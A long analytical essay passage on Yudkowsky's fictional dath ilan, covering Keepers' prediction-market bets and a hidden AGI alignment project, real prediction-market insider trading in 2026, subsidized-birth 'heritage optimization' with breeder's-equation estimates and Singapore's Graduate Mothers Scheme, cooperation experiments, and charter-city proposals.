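One of the flagged markets is on whether people in cryosuspension will eventually be revived. Only about a hundred dath ilani a year die beyond recovery. Everyone else who dies goes into cryosuspension, and the market price gives them a 97% chance of coming back to life. Keltham finds this absurdly high for something so distant, and concludes that the Keepers must know of something they could do, if they had to, that nobody else knows is possible.

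A forecaster is *calibrated* at 97% if 97% of the things they call 97% likely happen. The Keepers are therefore claiming that they could make thirty unrelated predictions as difficult as this one and expect only about one to be wrong. Keltham stresses that the figure covers everything that could go wrong. If revival needs four independent things, say good preservation, the survival of Civilization, safe storage and a working technique, then each must be about 99.2% likely, because 0.992 to the fourth power is roughly 0.97.

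Checking such a claim would require a long record. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made thirty predictions at 97% would get them all right about 40% of the time, and it would take several hundred predictions to reliably tell 97% from 95%. The Keepers could build that record on harvests and elections, but nobody has a record of predicting the first revival of the dead. Several readers thought 97% far too high for this reason. One pointed out that a political movement might decide to destroy the frozen bodies at some point over the centuries. Another replied that a careful civilization could make each such danger very small, and that 97% already allows for many of them.

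Market prices are also biased because nobody can collect on a bet if the world ends, a problem Hanson discusses in his original paper. Suppose revival were certain unless Civilization was destroyed first, and destruction had a 10% chance. The true probability of revival would be 90%, but contracts would sell for nearly a dollar. So if the 97% includes the survival of Civilization, as Keltham says, the Keepers must be holding the price below what an ordinary trader would pay. Hanson suggests having officials estimate the risk of destruction separately to correct for the bias.

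### The secret meeting

One of Yudkowsky's stories explains what the Keepers are hiding. A few generations before the main stories, the highest Keeper summoned the Nine Legislators to a secret meeting, and they soon called the 324 Representatives into a closed emergency session. She told the Representatives that the universe was more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that Civilization would have to shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving. She asked for limits on several major technologies, with far more electronic surveillance than people had ever considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's ablest people, in that and later generations, would pretend to burn out or retire, then work on a secret project under maximum security.

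The Keeper said she could explain her reasons to the Representatives, but that doing so immediately would increase the danger, because Civilization had not yet built a way to stop the information from spreading.

Yudkowsky connects the secret to artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that can do every kind of intellectual work. In the 2014 post he recalled that computing in dath ilan had stalled about ten years before he left, and that nobody there discussed advanced machine intelligence, engineered viruses or nanotechnology. In the 2021 question-and-answer session he said his schooling had prepared him to draw many correct conclusions as soon as someone on Earth mentioned AGI. For instance, children in dath ilan learn that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, though their teachers say the lesson is about hypothetical aliens. The hidden project works on *alignment*,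 the problem of making such machines do what people intend, and Civilization holds back computing until the project succeeds.

Yudkowsky told one reader that the 97% price means dath ilan really would solve alignment with at least that probability. Other readers objected that the price doesn't imply this, because dath ilan might revive its dead without ever building AGI.

### Secrets and open markets

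The Keepers' trades reveal some of what they know. Keltham worked out from one price that they had a secret means of reviving people. Their bets against computer science lessons could likewise lead a curious person to ask what was wrong with computers. Readers who defend the arrangement consider this acceptable. They argue that the secret is kept to prevent a disaster, so keeping it perfectly matters less than stopping a market that is about to favor a disastrous choice. They add that the Keepers can do this without giving reasons because everyone trusts them.

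But the more people trust the Keepers, the less their markets work like markets. Most traders know nothing about AGI and would be foolish to bet against people who know far more. One reader remarked that the resulting price is really a press statement from the Keepers. Another suggested that the Keepers might bet among themselves first, which would combine their opinions but lose the knowledge of everyone outside the order.

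Ordinary theory allows for an informed trader who moves a price alone. Hanson argues that other traders will let someone with real knowledge do this, and that someone without such knowledge will lose money trying. He uses the same argument against the fear that the rich could buy policies. But the argument has a serious gap in conditional markets. When the Keepers bet against teaching more computer science and the schools drop the plan, the exchange cancels the bets, so the Keepers lose nothing and nobody finds out whether they were right. Hanson's list of objections includes the general problem that a trader who keeps a good proposal's price low loses no money if nobody tries the proposal. He suggests small trials. Dath ilan could let one city teach the lessons, but the Keepers could bet against that too.

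Keltham accepts that corrupt Keepers could steer Civilization in this way. *dark ilan*, a fan fiction by Ozy Brennan and not part of Yudkowsky's own account, treats the problem as comedy. A cheese inspector named Vellam deduces that the AGI project exists and has to move into its hidden laboratory. He then notices that hiding how fast computers improve would not require hiding thousands of years of history. The Keepers in Brennan's story never lie, but they mislead people with true statements, so Vellam has to pay attention to what his Keeper avoids denying. The story's serious point is that an oath of honesty limits what Keepers may say but does little to limit what they can make people believe.

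The secret also seems hard to keep among a billion people who get paid for noticing things. If a fifth of the ablest people stopped working, wages and share prices would presumably move, and anyone who guessed why could profit from it. Defenders say that many dath ilani probably do think of AGI and quietly take the idea to a Keeper. This is plausible for people with dath ilan's education, but a few who preferred the money would be enough to expose the secret.

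Some readers think openness would work better. If people could bet on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, conditional markets could show which laws reduced the danger, and everyone would have a reason to support those laws. One reader proposed a way to bet on the end of the world. Bob, who expects the world to survive, gives Alice $50,000 now, and she repays $200,000 in five years if the world still exists. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for Alice only if she thinks the chance of doom is above 75%. The broader argument is strong, since people who can coordinate a revolution could probably agree not to build AGI.

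Hanson's paper describes a compromise for military secrets. Traders in the public markets could approve a rule that lets a closed group make certain decisions in private, and could still overrule the group in a particular case. The Representatives' closed session resembles this arrangement, except that the public cannot overrule a project it has never heard of.

### Real markets in 2026

Prediction markets on Earth have grown quickly. *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (Futrelle, 2026), a critical article in *The Nation*, cites figures from the research firm TRM Labs showing that monthly trading passed $20 billion in January 2026, up from $1.2 billion about a year before. The two largest companies, Polymarket and Kalshi, are together worth over $30 billion. Most of the betting is on sports.

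The evidence on accuracy that Hanson collected predates this boom. Betting markets came closer than major opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. These are good results, but they concern events rather than the effects of policies. The nearest case is the Iowa Electronic Markets, where prices in 1996 implied that Republicans would have won more votes with a candidate other than Bob Dole, but nobody could check this because they nominated Dole.

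Insider trading has become the most prominent problem. In early January 2026 a Polymarket account, probably about a week old, made $400,000 from a $33,000 bet that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose office. The profit implies that the account paid about eight cents per one-dollar contract. American forces then seized Maduro in an operation that even senior members of Congress had not heard about. Two other accounts made $230,000 between them. Futrelle also reports that the *New York Times* found that more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 were placed in the day before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February, and that at least 16 accounts made over $100,000 each.

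Insider bets can make prices more accurate, and Hanson's remedy for biased prices depends on insiders trading. But these bets can also warn an enemy, and an official who can bet on an unlikely decision has a reason to make it. In dath ilan, other traders can at least see from the flag that Keepers may be involved, whereas the Maduro bettor was anonymous.

Bettors have also tried to change the record of what happened. After an Iranian missile attack in March, bettors pressed Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for *The Times of Israel*, to write that Israel had intercepted the missile, and one of them threatened his life. Whoever counted the surviving infants for a policy market would face similar pressure.

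The American government once came close to running a market of the kind dath ilan uses. Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market, a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency that would have forecast how events in the Middle East depended on American policy. In July 2003 two senators attacked it as a way to bet on terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon cancelled it within 48 hours.

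## Reproductive policy and whether Earth could copy the institutions

All these institutions depend on people who are good at probability and at cooperating. Dath ilan gets such people partly from its schools and partly from heritage optimization, the policy of subsidizing births that Governance expects to raise inherited ability. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how many generations the average IQ took to reach 143.

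### Paying for births

In the 2021 question-and-answer session, Yudkowsky described a social norm, separate from the heritage optimization subsidy, that unhappy people should not have children. The norm works through what friends and neighbors think. Yudkowsky presents neither the norm nor the subsidy as a law that stops anyone from having a child.

TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, lists Keltham's ambitions as getting rich, marrying about two dozen women and having about 144 children. He is more selfish than most dath ilani, and Civilization would rather not pay for more people like him. He plans to pay for the children himself and prove Civilization wrong.

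Yudkowsky worked out the economics of subsidizing parents before he invented dath ilan. The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, had asked how to design a sympathetic fictional society that practices eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. In *Constructing fictional eugenics (LW edition)* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that the society should pay parents for the good their children will do for other people. Suppose a child would bring strangers $500,000 more in benefits than in costs, but a couple would need another $100,000 to want one. Without a subsidy, they stay childless and everyone is worse off. Anomaly (2014) makes the same diagnosis in *Public goods and procreation* and calls having children "the ultimate public goods problem".

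Yudkowsky would pay a large bonus at birth, because people care more about money now than money later, and provide free childcare so parents can have more children. The payment would depend on everything the child is likely to contribute to society, which is usually far more than the child will earn. Rare gene variants would increase the payment, since trying them out shows whether they are useful. Yudkowsky also considers taxing parents whose children would probably cost society more than they contributed, which he calls "more icky", or requiring a bond to cover schooling and health care. As far as he describes it, dath ilan uses only the subsidies.

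### How long a rise to 143 would take

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation,

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

*S*, the selection differential, is how far the parents' average exceeds the whole population's, counting each parent once per child. *h*², the heritability, is the share of that advantage the children inherit on average. *R* is the resulting rise in one generation.

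The table is only an illustration. It assumes a heritability of 0.5, generations of 30 years, and couples whose partners come from the same half of the IQ range. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average person in the upper half is 12 points above the mean. If upper-half couples have three children and lower-half couples have one, then *S* = (3 × 12 − 1 × 12) / 4 = 6, and the average rises by three points.

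| Children per couple, upper half and lower half | *S* | Rise per generation | Generations to gain 43 points | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 29 | 860 |
| 3 and 1 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 430 |
| 4 and 0 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 215 |

The last row would need something close to a ban on half the population having children. A voluntary scheme looks more like the first two rows, so it would need many centuries of steady policy. Halving the heritability doubles every figure in the last two columns. The equation assumes that heritability and variation stay the same, which is doubtful over a rise of almost three standard deviations.

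Using donors could raise average IQ faster. If a sperm donor has an IQ of 145 and the mother is average, the parents' mean is 22.5 points above the population's, and their child's expected gain is about 11 points. If one birth in ten used such a donor, the population's average would rise by about one point in a generation. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the basic test of his scheme is whether people would accept the inconvenience of using sperm banks and egg donors. Choosing among embryos by their genes would be faster still.

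### Who decides, and who obeys

Any such scheme needs somebody to decide which children are valuable. A commenter on *Constructing fictional eugenics (LW edition)* imagined the equivalent of the Texas school board taking over the scoring and charging parents a million dollars for a child who became an atheist or a homosexual. Yudkowsky replied that a bad genetic board in Montana would be acceptable if in the long run Montana perished and Singapore won. That reply depends on competition between governments, so it is a poor defense of dath ilan, where a single Governance pays the subsidies and has no rival.

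Parents may also respond less to incentives than the theory requires. Another commenter predicted that people would treat having their own biological children as sacred and pay whatever it cost. A tax would then make families poorer without changing which children are born. That is a good reason to use subsidies alone, though a subsidy that doesn't change anyone's decision only gives money to parents who would have had the child anyway.

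Yudkowsky found a subtler problem. A woman can have children by an outstanding sperm donor, while a man can't so easily get an outstanding egg, so a scheme that takes grandchildren into account will pay more for daughters. Suppose three girls are born for every boy. Every child still has a father, so unless donors father most of the children, the average son will have three times as many children as the average daughter. Most of those sons will have parents who ignored the incentives, so the scheme would breed people who ignore incentives, which he considers important to avoid. He proposes to keep recalculating the payments, so that the payment for sons rises as they become scarce.

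The norm against unhappy people having children has the same weakness. One reader of the 2021 session argued that many people would defy it, that those who respected it would disappear from the gene pool, and that only "totalitarian violence" could enforce it. How fast the obedient would decline depends on how many people the norm affects. Suppose 5% of people are unhappy and willingness to obey passes perfectly from parent to child. The obedient then have 5% fewer children than the defiant. If the two groups start at equal size, the obedient would still be about a third of the population after fifteen generations. Imperfect inheritance would slow the decline, and subsidies for cooperative parents might reverse it.

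Another reader replied that culture can enforce such norms, and that many people already treat those with severe disabilities as though they won't have children. The reader admitted that societies don't do this very ethically. Social pressure on someone who is already miserable can be cruel even without violence, and it gives them a reason to hide their misery instead of asking for help.

Another danger is that a mild policy could lead to harsher ones. In *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue Alexander published in 2023, a character named Adraste doubts that free condoms and subsidized sperm banks could raise the world's IQ by 15 points. She says that if the benefits really were so large, governments would be tempted to use measures that could achieve them. On the table's assumptions, she is right that gentle measures are slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how the Nazis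 went from imprisoning people they considered unhealthy to death camps, after which eugenics societies around the world changed their names. Dath ilani have hidden their own past, so they couldn't look up whether anything similar had happened there.

### Singapore's attempt

Singapore tried a small version of this policy in the 1980s. In August 1983 its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained in a national address that women with degrees were having too few children, while women without schooling had about twice as many. He believed that roughly 80% of ability was inherited. In 1984 the government gave graduate mothers with at least three children priority in choosing a primary school for them, and increased tax relief for educated mothers. It also offered S$10,000 to poor women with little education who agreed to sterilization after one or two children.

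The school priority, known as the Graduate Mothers Scheme, was unpopular even with many of the graduates it favored. In the December 1984 election the ruling party's share of the vote fell from 78% to 65%, and many observers partly blamed the scheme for the loss. A new education minister, Tony Tan, withdrew it in 1985.

The scheme ended too soon to show whether such incentives change births, let alone ability. It also used a cruder measure than Yudkowsky's, since a degree is a weak guide to what a particular child will contribute. It was bound to provoke more resentment than dath ilan's subsidies, because one family gets a place at a good school at another's expense, whereas a cash bonus spreads its cost over all taxpayers. But the sterilization grant was paid purely in cash, and it shows how quickly a government that encourages some births may start paying to prevent others.

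Singapore later offered cash for births to parents of every educational level. Its Baby Bonus began in 2001, when women were having about 1.4 children on average, and by 2023 the average was below one. It might have fallen further without the payments, but the decline somewhat supports the commenter who expected parents to be hard to persuade with money.

### Would cleverer people escape the traps?

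If dath ilan's institutions work only for a population like dath ilan's, these difficulties affect everything else in the design. One reader of the 2021 session argued that even such a population wouldn't be enough, using the FDA as an example. The agency's job is to make sure that each drug is safe and effective, which is a narrower aim than making people healthier. A cleverer FDA would let fewer errors through, but cleverer drug company staff would make fewer obvious errors and hide their lies better, so patients would be no better off.

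Another participant went further, arguing that people who never made mistakes would enforce bad rules perfectly, and that some things may work today only because regulators get tired, police officers forget half the laws and scientists stumble on discoveries by doing something illogical.

The opposing view is that the example leaves out the voters. If the average citizen understood basic economics, the scientific method and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a regulator couldn't convince the public that slow approvals protect them, and a city couldn't convince its residents that housing would get cheaper without more building. Most of the bad equilibria would end or never form. This seems right about failures that persist because the public misunderstands them, but it is less convincing about failures that persist because voters have little reason to study them. Even a brilliant voter has almost no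 chance of swinging an election, although the studying would take less effort.

Commenters on *Constructing fictional eugenics (LW edition)* had a similar argument about politicians. One expected smarter voters to push debate away from conspiracy theories and toward budgets. Another thought politicians would only become better liars, and preferred idiotic arguments because they are easy to recognize. A third cited research showing that more intelligent people agree more often with economists. The sceptic answered that the agreement might partly reflect the wealth and social circles that go with intelligence today, which would still vary in a cleverer society.

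### Intelligence and cooperation in the laboratory

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested part of the dispute in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave volunteers a test of abstract reasoning, then put the higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. Within each session, randomly matched pairs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12. After each round the pair had a 75% chance of playing again, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

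Compare a player who always defects with one who cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Over an average match they earn:

| | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate conditionally** | 4 × 48 = 192 | 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 |
| **Always defect** | 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 | 4 × 25 = 100 |

Conditional cooperation is therefore the better strategy if the partner has more than about a 16% chance of also being a conditional cooperator. Repetition makes the Prisoner's Dilemma resemble the choice between Craigslist and Danslist.

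The two groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then rose among the higher scorers until nearly everyone cooperated, and fell among the lower scorers. The gap came from small differences in how people responded to a partner's last move, which added up over many rounds. When the experimenters cut the chance of another round to 50%, the groups no longer differed. By the same arithmetic, cooperating is then the better choice only if the partner's chance of being a conditional cooperator is above 38%. Intelligence also made little difference in games that required coordination but offered no lasting temptation to cheat.

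Both sides can use these results. The higher scorers escaped a trap that caught the lower scorers, without a government or any special training. But changing one number in the rules removed their advantage, so the incentives mattered at least as much as the people.

A later experiment by the same three economists, reported in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), compared groups separated by score with mixed groups. Lower scorers earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, and higher scorers earned less. Higher scorers also punished defection more harshly in mixed groups.

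A society is much harder than these games, where the players knew the payoffs, saw exactly what their partner had done and could respond immediately. The parent of a child with liver disease faces a regulator, a hospital and several journals, none of which she will deal with again on equal terms. The players also couldn't rewrite the rules, which is what dath ilani are supposed to be best at.

The experiments also leave out agreement about goals. One reader thought dath ilan looked more like a world where everyone agreed with Yudkowsky about everything than a world of economists. This is nearly true by definition, since the median dath ilani is Yudkowsky. People who want the same things have less to bargain over, which could explain much of dath ilan's success even if its people were no cleverer than we are.

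### Power and missing mechanisms

Some readers object that economics is "downstream of power". They argue that powerful people decide which markets may exist, and would subsidize or manipulate them until they produced acceptable results. One reader compared this to the Chinese story of a minister who brought a deer to court, called it a horse and noted who dared to disagree. Betting on an official's policy could likewise become a way of showing loyalty.

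The yearly rehearsal of revolution shows that Yudkowsky thinks about power. But the rehearsal works because the population can already organize itself, so it can't explain how the first such population got control of its government.

Other readers complained that the 2021 answers described results without explaining the mechanisms. One said Yudkowsky would have been more honest to admit that he had no idea how dath ilan managed these things. The complaint is less fair to planecrash, which describes votes and accountability in great detail. It still applies to heritage optimization. The difficult part there is calculating a child's value to strangers, and Yudkowsky concedes in his post that everything depends on whether anyone can get this right.

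A related worry is that Earth's institutions, though clumsy, may be hard to cheat. One reader expected that replacing juries with expert detectives would send many innocent people to prison, because detectives who learn to trust weak clues rarely find out when they were wrong. Anyone copying a dath ilani institution would have to check what problems the old one had been preventing.

### Starting from here

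In a 2022 LessWrong discussion about building a dath ilan on Earth, one participant proposed that a single state, perhaps New Hampshire, start by legalizing prediction markets in defiance of federal law. Good forecasters would get rich, voters would look up each policy's likely effects, and politicians would find it harder to bluff. Eventually land taxes would replace income taxes, and health care would cost a tenth as much.

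Other critics doubted that voters would care about the prices, or would keep trusting them when the prices favored the other party. One critic imagined someone betting $5,000 that the economy would boom if a candidate named Alice became president. Low market odds of a boom under Alice help her lose, and the exchange refunds the bet because she never took office. The bettor has gone months without the money, can't show that the market was wrong, and votes to ban prediction markets next time.

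Americans can now bet legally on a very large scale, but no legislature has handed its forecasting over to a market. Legalization, the first step, was not enough. Someone also has to pay for markets on dull questions and persuade officials to use them, and officials have little to gain from a forecast that might embarrass them.

A new city could adopt several institutions at once, which matters because some of them are useful only together. In Yudkowsky and Ravid's example, electric cars would need automatic driving, automatic driving would need closed and predictable tunnels, and the tunnels would need electric cars because gasoline engines would fill them with fumes. On an empty site, one developer could build all three. Dath ilani learn about Nash equilibria at age nine and regard breaking such circular dependencies as a shared duty.

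Participants in the 2022 discussion suggested Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. It had its own business regulations, and a company was already testing a gene therapy there. Honduras repealed the law behind such zones that year, and Próspera's developers responded by claiming about $10.7 billion. In 2024 the country's supreme court declared the zones unconstitutional. Próspera's supporters had counted on a 50-year guarantee against changes in the law. Such a guarantee protects experiments, but it also stops Hondurans from voting them out. Dath ilan's government, by contrast, is supposed to rule only as long as people choose not to remove it.

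Similar plans exist in the United States. Bella Caledonia's *On Freedom Cities* (2025), a hostile commentary, quotes a *Newsweek* report that the Freedom Cities Coalition had told the White House how agreements between states could create lightly regulated cities. Under such an agreement, at least two states would set aside land along their shared border. *On Freedom Cities* calls the planned cities "corporate colonies".

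A new city can also choose its residents, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that any of this would require better people. Such a city might succeed, but that would be weak evidence that the same institutions would suit everybody else. If the result of the mixed-group experiment applies here, the people who moved would gain, and their leaving would make those who stayed behind worse off.

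Libertarians have already tried to move to New Hampshire together, using a pledge much like the conditional ones the Visitor recommends. The Free State Project asked people to promise to move within five years of the pledge reaching 20,000 signatures. It reached that number in February 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 people had moved.
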